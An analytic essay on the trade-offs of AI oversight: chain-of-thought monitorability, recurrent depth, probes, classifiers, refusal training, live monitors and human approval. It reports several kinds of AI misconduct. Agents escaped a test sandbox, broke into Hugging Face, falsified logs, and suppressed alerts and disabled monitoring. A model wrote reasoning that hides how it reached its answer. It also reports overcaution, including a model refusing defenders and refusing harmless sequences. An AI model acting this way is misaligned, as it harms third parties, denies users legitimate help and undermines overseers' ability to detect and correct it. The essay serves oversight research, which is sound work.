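CoT controllability and no-CoT capability both rose sharply with Astra. OpenAI measures controllability with more than 13,000 tasks, each of which pairs an ordinary exam question or coding problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. A model that can't follow these harmless instructions probably can't tailor its reasoning to mislead a monitor either, so OpenAI treats a rising score as an early warning.

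By March 2026 OpenAI had tested 13 reasoning models, and none followed such instructions more than 15.4% of the time. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were failing to comply, but kept failing. OpenAI called the result good news for monitoring.

Six months later, one task in the system card required models to answer a physics question while alternating capital and lowercase letters in their reasoning. GPT-5.5 Thinking spent much of its chain of thought discussing whether to obey, then broke the rule. Sol wrote mostly in symbols, apparently to avoid the problem. Astra alternated its letters from the first word, and all three answered correctly. Another task required the models to think about anything except the question. Astra described sunlight crossing a wooden desk, then correctly answered a question about a historical official, so a monitor reading its chain of thought would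 learn nothing about where the answer came from.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran its own tests before the release and measured no-CoT capability as a *time horizon*. A model with a ten-minute horizon solves half of the competition mathematics problems that take a person about ten minutes, without writing out its reasoning first.

| Measure | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
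|---|---|---|---|
| Chains that follow the instruction, at 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Samples that follow the instruction (AISI) | not given | 48% | 93% |
| No-CoT time horizon in mathematics (AISI) | not given | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The first two rows come from separate tests, so their figures can't be compared. OpenAI compared reasoning chains of similar length because longer ones are harder to control, and AISI also found that Astra's control weakened over longer reasoning. The time horizon grew more than eightfold, but AISI warned that some of the problems might have appeared in Astra's training, which would inflate its result.

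AISI could usually understand Astra's raw reasoning, though it was more compressed than earlier models' reasoning and had more phrases with no clear meaning. Outsiders rarely read the raw text and depend on summaries instead, but up to 80% of the summaries were missing for long simulated cyberattacks. AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors and made no claim about how easy it is to monitor overall.

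### Recurrent depth

Shortly before the release, the news site The Information reported that Astra used a technique that would make models reveal less of their thinking. The technique is *recurrent depth*, and models that use it are sometimes called looped transformers. Marcus (2026) responded to the report in *Red Alert* that OpenAI was about to cross a safety red line.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer receives a long list of numbers for every token, does a calculation on them, and passes the result to the next layer. The model writes a token after the last layer, so the number of layers limits how many calculations it can do in a row before writing.

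With recurrent depth, the model sends the same text through some of its layers again before writing. If it has L layers and passes through R of them k times, the number of consecutive steps is

(L − R) + R × k.

A model with 100 layers that runs 40 of them three times does 60 + 120 = 180 steps instead of 100, with no extra parameters. The extra steps might let a model work out the earlier train-ticket price without writing "20 × 17 = 340". The 340 still exists inside the model, but as a pattern across thousands of numbers, where a monitor can't simply read it.

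A hypothetical example shows why a developer would want a looped model. Suppose the ordinary model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning at 100 layer-steps each, or 100,000 layer-steps in total. The looped model needs only 400 tokens at 180 layer-steps each, or 72,000 in total. That is 28% less computation, but it also leaves the monitor with 60% less text to read.

A looped model still has to write out some of its reasoning when a problem needs more than its 180 steps. Researchers worry more about designs that would remove this limit by carrying the internal numbers forward from one token to the next. They call such private reasoning *neuralese*. Alex Mallen, a safety researcher, argued that continuing in this direction would probably lead to models that can reason privately without limit.

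Within hours of the report, Pachocki replied that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The hypothetical model above would fit that description. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had said the news would be very bad if true, welcomed the clarification and urged companies to go no further until they have better ways of inspecting models.

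### Why monitorability fell

OpenAI attributed the decline to a jump in Astra's intelligence. Tomek Korbak, then a researcher at the company, gave the same explanation and ruled out direct training pressure on the reasoning or changes in architecture. In the system card, OpenAI said it was fairly confident that there was no significant direct grading of the reasoning, and quite confident that architecture did not cause the rise in controllability. It found that controllability had risen together with capability without chain-of-thought reasoning.

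Critics outside the company doubted that this fully explained the change. *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) notes that no-CoT capability had for years grown at about half the rate of capability with written reasoning, until Astra broke the pattern. It argues that general progress would have continued the old trend, so something else must have changed. However, the argument relies heavily on AISI's time horizon, and would be much weaker if the test problems had been in Astra's training data.

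A second objection, which doesn't depend on that figure, is that controllability rose during reinforcement learning in Astra but not in earlier models. This suggests that something in the training caused the rise. Critics suggested that pressure on the answers had also affected the reasoning, or that the training text now contained many accounts of AI companies monitoring their models' thoughts. They also noticed that monitorability had fallen most in tests where the reasoning could count against the model. The length of the reasoning explains part of that pattern, but not the remaining gaps on patients' opinions and destructive actions.

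Pachocki partly agreed about training. He wrote that models now reason while talking to people, working with other AI systems and using tools, and that developers have to supervise many of those exchanges. This makes it harder to separate the reasoning that OpenAI wants to leave alone from the behaviour it has to correct. For instance, a message to another agent is an action that a grader should see, but it may also contain much of the model's thinking.

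In November 2026 OpenAI published a study of how training and architecture affect models' controllability and their capability without chain-of-thought reasoning. Better text prediction during pretraining and some architectural changes raised capability without chain-of-thought. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could raise controllability.

These results are consistent with all the explanations. The system card had ruled out architecture as the cause of higher controllability, but architecture can still reduce the need for written reasoning, as the critics feared. Training can increase a model's control over its reasoning, which supports the critics' second objection. OpenAI cautions that controllability and the need for written reasoning are imperfect proxies for monitorability.

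### Better prediction and unwritten reasoning

The effect of text prediction is the most troublesome for developers, because pretraining exists to improve it. The usual measure is *perplexity*. If a model gave the words that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity on that text is

1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

Suppose a model gave the next two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Their product is 1/16, whose square root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal of that, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

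A model with lower perplexity, meaning one that predicts text better, should need to write out less of its reasoning. People often state a result without showing their working, as when an invoice gives a total or a chess book gives the best move. To predict the total, a model has to do the addition inside its layers, because the text leaves out the steps. Learning to predict such text better therefore makes the model better at calculating without writing out the steps.

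*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, December 2026) compiled evidence of a strong correlation between a raw model's perplexity and the finished model's capability without chain of thought. The correlation can't isolate the cause, since models with lower perplexity also tend to be newer and larger. But it agrees with OpenAI's study, and draganover asks every leading developer to publish the same comparison. A looped design can add to the effect.

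AISI's tests suggest that the problem goes beyond one release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening in AISI's pre-release tests, some faster than AISI expected. AISI had warned in May that this was likely unless somebody intervened.

The explanations imply very different monitorability taxes. Limiting recurrent depth makes models somewhat less efficient. Changing the training data or the way graders treat messages may reduce performance only slightly, but nobody has shown that either change would bring controllability back down. Avoiding the effect of better prediction would mean limiting the pretraining that makes models better at almost everything.

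### What OpenAI gave up

OpenAI did accept some drawbacks. It kept the depth of computation low by Pachocki's measure, and it has no plans to let customers run Astra without reasoning. It also monitors all of Astra's tool use when outside customers run it, which it says takes significant computing power.

OpenAI released Astra anyway. Its main argument was that Astra behaves better than Sol, so a weaker monitor has less misbehaviour to catch. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Critics replied that some of OpenAI's evidence of good behaviour came from reading Astra's chains of thought. If a model writes down less of its planning, a monitor that reads its reasoning may raise fewer flags even though its behaviour hasn't improved. This objection applies less to tests that look only at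 a model's actions.

OpenAI says it will not accept further losses of monitorability beyond a limit, which it has not specified, unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. According to a summary of his essay, Pachocki expects OpenAI to hold back further scaling unilaterally if necessary, but thinks one company's restraint won't be enough. So far OpenAI has added monitoring and given up some efficiency, but it has not withheld a more capable model to keep its reasoning readable.

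### Whether readable reasoning is worth defending

Pachocki concedes that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing", yet he wants developers to protect it. He argues that because developers grade a model's answers, good answers may show only that the model has learned what graders reward. Reasoning that nobody grades gives some idea of how the model will behave in situations that training didn't cover.

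In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who took part in an outside investigation, described how the investigators relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought. Some agents had falsified records of their own actions, so those records alone could have been misleading. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) likewise treats understanding an incident afterwards as a purpose of oversight, along with stopping an agent before it does harm.

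Korbak said that the day a leading laboratory trains a large recurrent or otherwise unmonitorable model would be one of the darkest of the current AI era. He did not think Astra was such a model. He believed there was currently no good substitute for monitoring the chain of thought.

The first argument against devoting heavy resources to readable reasoning is efficiency. Watts and Sokol note that many people expect unreadable reasoning to prevail eventually, because human language is unlikely to be the most compact form for it. A developer who kept reasoning readable would then give up more and more efficiency to protect a tool that was becoming less useful. OpenAI's position is partly compatible with this view. OpenAI describes the model's underlying alignment as its main protection when the model is used outside the company, and says that monitorability need not come from the chain of thought.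 The most destructive actions are also usually visible without it.

The weaker part of that case is its reliance on visible actions. Watching actions helps when an agent deletes a database, but sabotaged safety research can look like an honest mistake. The efficiency argument is more serious, but it concerns the long run, and readable reasoning can be worth keeping for two years even if it won't last for ten. Developers also benefit from keeping it. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) includes ordinary mistakes among the things that a monitor needs to detect, and customers want fewer of those. How long to keep reasoning readable depends on how soon another method can provide the same oversight.

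### Probes and translated activity

Training can restore some readability. Anwar and colleagues improved monitorability in all three models they had deliberately made harder to monitor, including one trained on invented documents. Such training might reverse a habit of writing uninformative chains, but it is unlikely to remove a model's ability to solve a thirty-minute problem without writing out its reasoning.

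An activation monitor, or *probe*, doesn't need the model to write anything. It reads the activations, which are the numbers passing between the layers, and combines them into a score:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b.

Each a is an activation, and training sets the weights w and the constant b from examples that people labelled as good or bad behaviour. The probe raises a flag if the score is above a threshold. The model has already computed the activations, so a probe that reads 10,000 of them adds only about 10,000 multiplications per token, compared with billions for a large model.

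Having a second model read the text costs far more, in some cases 20% of the cost of running the first one, according to Watts and Sokol. A developer could save most of that by using a probe to select only suspicious cases for the second model. If the probe flags 5% of the traffic, the cost of reading falls from 20% to about 1%. But if the probe misses one bad case in five, those cases never reach the second model, however accurate it is.

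Probes are ready for use. In September OpenAI said activation monitoring was among the alternatives it was investigating, and by late October its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) listed probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring. The later layers are a model reviewer, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and human staff. But probes find only the kinds of behaviour that their training examples cover and may fail in unfamiliar situations, whereas a chain of thought can reveal a plan that nobody thought to look for.

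Tools that describe a model's internal activations in words are meant to recover that advantage. A person or another model can read the description much as they would a chain of thought.

A translation can also be fluent but wrong, and the reader has no original text to compare it with, a problem that a probe's simple score doesn't raise. Watts and Sokol make a similar complaint about mechanistic interpretability, the wider effort to explain a model's internal workings. They say researchers often can't verify its conclusions and are struggling to scale its methods to the most advanced models.

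### Models designed for monitoring

Watts and Sokol propose designing models so that a monitor can see which abilities they are using. Many current models are *mixtures of experts*, in which each layer contains many small networks and a router sends each token to only a few of them. In ordinary training, the experts specialise in ways that are hard to interpret. Watts and Sokol would assign some experts a subject or skill from the start.

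The model has a general part that plans and routes the work, followed by specialist modules for dangerous subjects such as virology or hacking, and a module for everything else. A final shared part turns the results into output. During training, the developer labels virology texts and lets them change mainly the virology module, so that the rest of the model learns as little virology as possible. The same kind of training would concentrate deception, long-term strategy and avoiding detection in particular modules.

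A monitor would then watch the router. A student's question about how viruses enter cells would use the virology module and little else. Heavy use of that module together with the experts for avoiding detection would be much rarer, and the system could respond by switching the module off or alerting a person. Reading the router takes almost no extra computation, because the model has to make its routing choices anyway. Those choices would also be hard to hide without losing the abilities the modules provide.

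The signal would still be ambiguous. A model may use its deception experts to judge whether a web page is deceptive. A company that hires an agent to test its defences wants both hacking skill and attention to detection, so the most suspicious combination would also appear in legitimate work.

Nobody has tested the full design. Watts and Sokol expect the loss of capability to be tolerable because mixtures of experts already work well, but their design restricts what each expert can learn, while an ordinary mixture lets its experts learn whatever helps most. Dangerous knowledge could also leak into the general parts of the model, where the router would not reveal it. A developer would probably have to commit to the design before pretraining, when changing course is most expensive, but can add a probe to a finished model.

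## Classifiers, refusals and live monitoring

While Watts and Sokol's design remains untested, developers add safeguards to the models they already have. A classifier blocks dangerous questions and answers, safety training teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests, and a second model monitors what an agent does. These safeguards don't help a customer with an ordinary request, and they sometimes block a useful answer. Their private benefit has to come from the losses they prevent.

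### How a classifier works

A classifier reads a text and gives it a score. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two that Anthropic built to stop people getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The input classifier reads a customer's question and blocks it if it looks harmful. The output classifier reads the answer while the model is writing it. After each token, it estimates the probability that the finished answer will be harmful and cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. Customers can therefore read the answer as it is written, without waiting for a check at the end.

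To train the classifiers, the team wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. The list permits explanations of high-school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote example questions and answers for each category. If a new threat appears, the team can edit the list and generate new examples.

The first version was very strict. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, offered up to $15,000, and estimated that they spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to nearly all of the ten forbidden test questions. But this version refused far too many requests to be a practical product.

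A second version, meant for real use, refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised the refusal rate on real customer traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. The thousands of hours of human attacks were on the stricter version, so they don't show how well this one would resist such attacks.

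### A cheaper classifier

A year later Anthropic had cut the computing required to a small fraction of the earlier amount. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the pair of classifiers with one "exchange" classifier that reads each answer together with its question, because some answers look harmless on their own. This change increased computing by 50%, but attackers found serious weaknesses about half as often.

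The team then added a smaller classifier that screened traffic first and passed only about 10% of it to the full classifier. In the final system, a probe does this screening with almost no added compute and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. The decision to block depends on both the probe's score and the full classifier's score.

| System | Computing (older design = 100) | Real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per 100,000 attack attempts |
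|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 1.9 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.9 |
| Small classifier, then full one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.9 |
| Probe, then full classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.5 |

The final system uses about 1/29 as much computing as the older design. Anthropic's headline figure of a 40-fold saving is relative to the exchange classifier. If the older design still added 23.7% to the computing needed to run a model, the new one would add about 0.8%. This is only a rough estimate, because both the classifiers and the models they protect have changed.

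Refusals fell by less than Cunningham and colleagues' main comparison suggests. They compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the older design refused only 0.073% when they tested it themselves. The last column is also uncertain, because its final figure is based on a single weakness found in about 198,000 attempts. Even so, the researchers clearly reduced an alignment tax in Christiano's sense. The tax hasn't become negative, because the classifier still does nothing for an ordinary customer, but it is now small enough that a developer could use the classifier without much effect on prices.

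### Who loses the useful answers

A weapons classifier rarely blocks recipes, homework or holiday plans, so its average block rate over all traffic is much lower than the rate biologists see. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested Claude models on screening biological sequences, some for toxins and some harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 83% of the toxins and 38% of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% of the toxins and 7% of the harmless sequences, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused almost none of either.

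Opus therefore refused nearly as many toxins as Sonnet but less than a fifth as many harmless sequences. This difference would matter much more to a laboratory choosing between them than a refusal rate of 0.05% across all customers. For a laboratory using Sonnet on such sequences, the share of good work wrongly withheld in the break-even calculation at the start would be 0.38, which is enough to make Sonnet useless for that job.

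### Training a model to refuse

Refusal training, unlike a classifier, changes the model's parameters, which also store its ability to do mathematics and write code. In the simplest method, the developer collects harmful questions, pairs each with a refusal, and trains the model to imitate the refusals.

*Safety Tax* measured what this did to s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model. The researchers trained it with five passes over 1,000 examples. One set had a short, fixed line of reasoning followed by a refusal, and the other had long reasoning about the request. The accuracy figures below are averages over tests of competition mathematics, general mathematics and graduate-level science.

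| Version of the model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on reasoned refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on short refusals made the model almost completely safe by this measure, but worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training. Presumably it learned to stop thinking early. Training on reasoned refusals lowered its reasoning score by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to nearly a third of the harmful questions.

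The drop in performance also depended on the model. With reasoned refusals, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model lost one point on the science test, and its harmful answers fell from 51% to 42%. A third model, LIMO, lost eight points and became no safer. Some of the measured harm was minor. For example, the researchers expected a safe model to refuse a request for a Spanish swear word, but a customer learning Spanish might count that refusal as a fault.

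Newer work suggests that crude training caused much of the loss. According to *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), training a model to imitate text it did not write spreads changes across the whole response and disturbs general reasoning. The paper proposes training the model on its own responses and concentrating the changes on the few words where it decides how to treat the request. That fits the DeepSeek result, because a related DeepSeek model had written the reasoned refusals.

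Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, train on safety and reasoning together and remove the conflict between them. Each training step pushes the parameters in some direction. If the safety push s partly opposes the reasoning push r, meaning that s · r is negative, the method replaces s with

s − (s · r ÷ r · r) × r.

Suppose a model had only two parameters, with safety step s = (3, −1) and reasoning step r = (0, 2). Then s · r is −2 and r · r is 4, so the new safety step is (3, −1) + 0.5 × (0, 2) = (3, 0). This removes the part of the safety step that would have undone the reasoning step and keeps the rest.

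The safety training barely changed average scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge, which went from 65.5 to 64.8 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 73.4 to 73.8 for a 14-billion-parameter one. But the smaller model now refused 48% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, up from 5%. Extra training on harmless prompts reduced this to 22% and also lowered the model's safety score by about three points. The smaller model's reasoning scores appear to come from the version without this extra training. A developer that ran only reasoning tests would miss the increase in refusals.

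Refusal training may also leave dangerous knowledge in the model. *EvalSafetyGap* surveys evidence from selected models that this training changes refusals more readily than knowledge. If so, it is easier to keep the loss in performance small, but a successful jailbreak can still extract the dangerous knowledge, which is a good reason to add a classifier.

### Teaching new skills without losing good behaviour

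Training a model for a new skill can also damage its safe behaviour. *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues) compared seven ways of preventing this. In one experiment, the researchers taught a small model to find greatest common divisors. In many of the training examples, a user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and the assistant confirmed it. The model got better at mathematics, but it also started agreeing with users who were wrong, even about medicine. To counter this, the researchers had only a limited set of examples in which an assistant corrects mistakes about capital cities. In the other experiment, a model learned to give bad medical advice, and the researchers used about 300 examples of good behaviour to try to stop the bad behaviour from spreading to other subjects.

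Adding the good examples to the medical training did not help unless they were weighted so heavily that the model got worse at the new task. A fairly simple alternative did better in both experiments. It penalized the model whenever its word probabilities on the good examples drifted from the original model's. In the mathematics experiment, removing conflicts between training updates, much as Sun and colleagues do, gave the best balance, though results varied a lot between training runs.

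Every method still involved some trade-off. The models were small, and the researchers chose training data with an obvious flaw, so the size of the trade-off may differ in commercial models. The ranking is still useful to developers because the obvious approach of mixing in some good examples was among the worst.

### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI changed what it rewarded, which reduced the harm refusals did to its models' usefulness. Its earlier models had learned to answer a request fully if they judged it acceptable and to refuse it otherwise. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows the weakness of this approach with two versions of a question about igniting fireworks. OpenAI's o3 answered one in full but refused the other, which asked for the same information in more suspicious words.

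For GPT-5 OpenAI graded the answer instead of guessing at the customer's intention. One grader scores how safe the answer is, from 0 to 1, and another scores how helpful it is. The reward is

reward = helpfulness × safety.

Suppose a user asks how thieves steal cars (the scores here are invented). Full instructions might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so their reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.2 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.2. A general account of common methods, with advice on protecting a car, might score 0.7 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.7. Training favours the last answer, which is also what most people asking would want.

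The best-controlled test compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in this part of their training. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's safety policy, rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the new version more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained version more helpful 30% of the time. GPT-5 beat o3 by similar margins, but those models differ in many other ways.

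The remaining failures were also less serious. On questions about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The smaller model did become slightly less safe on openly malicious requests, although Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were mostly mild.

OpenAI's automatic helpfulness scale is somewhat biased towards safe completions, because a bare refusal gets the lowest score and safe alternatives earn points. The human reviewers' preference for safe completions is better evidence. Safe completions therefore have a negative tax compared with refusal training. A chemist who needs the withheld detail is still worse off than with an unrestricted model, but gets more help than a refusal would give.

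### A second model watching an agent

Filters made for chatbots look for forbidden answers, so they miss much of the harm an agent can do through its actions. A live monitor receives a record of the agent's actions, often with its chain of thought, and a description of the behaviour to look for. It can block an action before it happens, or let the agent continue and alert a person if something looks wrong.

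Blocking adds delay. If an agent takes 200 steps and each approval takes two seconds (invented figures), the job takes almost seven minutes longer. Alerting someone afterwards avoids the delay, but the agent may finish a harmful action before anyone reads the alert. Monitoring also adds computation, from almost none for a probe to the 20% that Watts and Sokol cite for some monitors that read text.

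Dismissing false alarms takes staff time. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand. If each false alarm takes ten minutes to dismiss, the company needs about 21 people working eight-hour days to handle them.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a strict version of this arrangement. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. Serious alerts page researchers and security engineers. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The company introduced these rules after a monitoring gap had serious consequences, and it says it is using significantly more computing for this monitoring.

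### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but they got out, began cooperating, and broke into other companies' systems, mostly while looking for ways to pass the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the agents rarely gave up on a task even when it seemed impossible.

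OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). They also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI reports that the incident did not affect its customers' data.

OpenAI had switched off certain safeguards for these evaluations so that the results would reflect what the models could do. That is a reasonable argument against a safeguard that blocks actions or changes an agent's behaviour, but it doesn't apply to a monitor that only reads and raises an alarm. OpenAI already ran such monitors on many of its large training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations.

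OpenAI says that the monitoring system it was running in August would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company had improved its monitors' ability to catch this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so the system available in early July might have done worse. OpenAI also found that its usual ChatGPT instructions and software could make a model over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test.

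An alert is useful only if someone acts on it. Sabin reports that a security tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. A month earlier, another team had seen agents gain forbidden internet access. OpenAI now accepts that some of these signals should have led to an earlier response.

Although no monitor was in place where the agents were attacking, a safety refusal hindered the people defending against them. *When guardrails go wrong* describes how Hugging Face asked a commercially hosted model to help analyse records of the attack, and the model refused. The company instead ran GLM 5.2, an open model, on its own computers.

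### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The state calls the company's conduct a public nuisance and its safety promises deceptive (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

Monitoring is central to the case. AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the allegation that OpenAI developed and tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public". Bonta also cites OpenAI's later disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If agents can do this, the developer has to protect the monitor from them as well as install it.

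Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Some independent evidence supports part of this claim. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, argues that expert assessments and security benchmarks had already led researchers to expect that leading models could carry out such an attack. Researchers could expect this without knowing that a model would attempt one, although the warnings in May and June gave some reason to expect an attempt. OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

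### A bill every day and a loss every few years

Before July 2026 a manager at OpenAI could have looked at the cost of monitoring these evaluations and seen no comparable loss to set against it. Some invented figures show why that comparison misleads. Suppose monitoring costs $20,000 a day. Without it, a serious incident happens once every 1,000 days on average and costs $50 million, and the monitor would prevent 80% of such incidents. The expected saving per day is

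0.8 × $50,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = $40,000.

The monitor is worth twice what it costs. But even without a monitor, the chance of a year with no incident is 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 69%. In most years, a manager who cancelled the monitoring would save $7.3 million and appear to have made a good decision.

A year without incidents is also weak evidence that the risk is low. If incidents happened every 122 days on average, about eight times as often as assumed, one year in twenty would still pass without any. Keeping the monitor makes the record even harder to interpret, because nobody can tell whether the lack of incidents was due to the monitor or to luck. The same difficulty affects a single decision, such as whether to stop an evaluation after an alert, because stopping delays the research that day, while continuing usually does no harm.

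Better estimates would not solve the whole problem, because other people bear part of the loss, as in the break-even calculation. If their share of the $50 million is 60%, the developer's expected saving drops to $16,000 a day, less than the monitor costs. OpenAI bore part of the actual loss, since it had to rebuild its defences and pause some training, which it says meant significant cost and delay to its research. A ruling for California could make OpenAI bear more of it.

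## Human approval, testing before release and pauses

Unlike monitors, which mostly add computing, other forms of oversight mostly add delay. An agent stops until its user approves a command, new code goes unused until a colleague has read it, and a finished model isn't released until its tests are over. The developer loses this time even if nobody finds a problem.

### People and AI together

On average, experiments have found that a person checking an AI system's answers does worse than the better of the two working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the person alone, the system alone and both together. To put the comparisons on one scale, it divided each difference in performance by the standard deviation of the scores, so 0.5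 means half a standard deviation.

On average, the combinations of people and AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone. The results varied widely between tasks.

| Comparisons | Combination against the better of the two |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating content | +0.19 |
| Person better alone | +0.46 |
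| System better alone | −0.54 |

The figure for creating content comes from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, but the gap between it and the figure for decisions probably isn't.

One group of experiments in the sample shows how the results in the last two rows can arise. People tried to spot fake hotel reviews or identify birds in photographs, with help from a system that was right 73% of the time. On the reviews, their accuracy rose from 55% alone to 69% with help, which was still worse than the system alone. On the birds, it rose from 81% to 90%, which was better than either the people or the system alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the system is wrong. In more than 95% of the systems in the sample, the person saw the AI's suggestion and then made the final decision, much as an approver does.

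Newer AI has not changed the pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier sample. Human-AI combinations beat people alone by 0.53 and trailed the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.35. The second figure is less certain because it uses only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction, with only small human checks. Combinations tended to do better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task.

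As in the earlier break-even calculation, a better system makes checking harder to justify. Suppose the system is right with probability p, and a reviewer corrects a share d of its wrong answers but spoils a share f of its right ones. The reviewer raises accuracy only if

d ÷ f > p ÷ (1 − p).

If the system is right 73% of the time, a reviewer must be at least 2.7 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, or accuracy will fall. The ratio rises to 19 when the system is right 95% of the time, and to 99 when it is right 99% of the time. In the last case, a reviewer who spoils one right answer in a hundred would have to correct almost every mistake to keep accuracy the same.

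The formula counts all mistakes equally, so it undervalues a reviewer who lets small errors through but stops the ruinous ones. Legal, ethical or safety reasons can also rule out leaving a decision to the system alone, according to the 2024 analysis.

### What users do with approval prompts

By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users to approve commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users approved them without reading.

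Better evidence comes from an experiment in which a research firm had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent. Partway through, the firm replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Real users may be more careful, because the testers were not working on their own projects. But a quarter of real users' interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off, so many users were not reviewing requests at all.

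Users treat plans differently from individual commands, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Users know what they want, while the agent has to guess, and reading one plan is less tiring than judging a hundred commands. Approval adds information when the approver knows something the system doesn't and has enough attention left to use it. Someone who approves the sixtieth command of the afternoon without reading it only adds delay. If 100 requests take 10 seconds each (an invented figure), the user spends about 17 minutes on them and, at the testers' rate, stops about one dangerous command in seven.

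In August 2026 Anthropic made a classifier the default approver for individual and team subscribers. The classifier had blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Business customers who switched to it shipped about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code), though they may have been more productive anyway. The classifier therefore seems to improve performance compared with approval prompts. Anthropic has an interest in this result, and it doesn't report how many safe commands the classifier blocked in the experiment. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

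### Reviewing twice as much code

Code review is a slower kind of approval, in which a colleague reads a change before it becomes part of the product. For *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), He, Agarwal and colleagues followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, using AI. By April 2026 the average active developer was writing 2.09 times as many pull requests as before the target. The researchers attribute a rise of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 for everyone at once, and they can't tell how much of it was due to AI.

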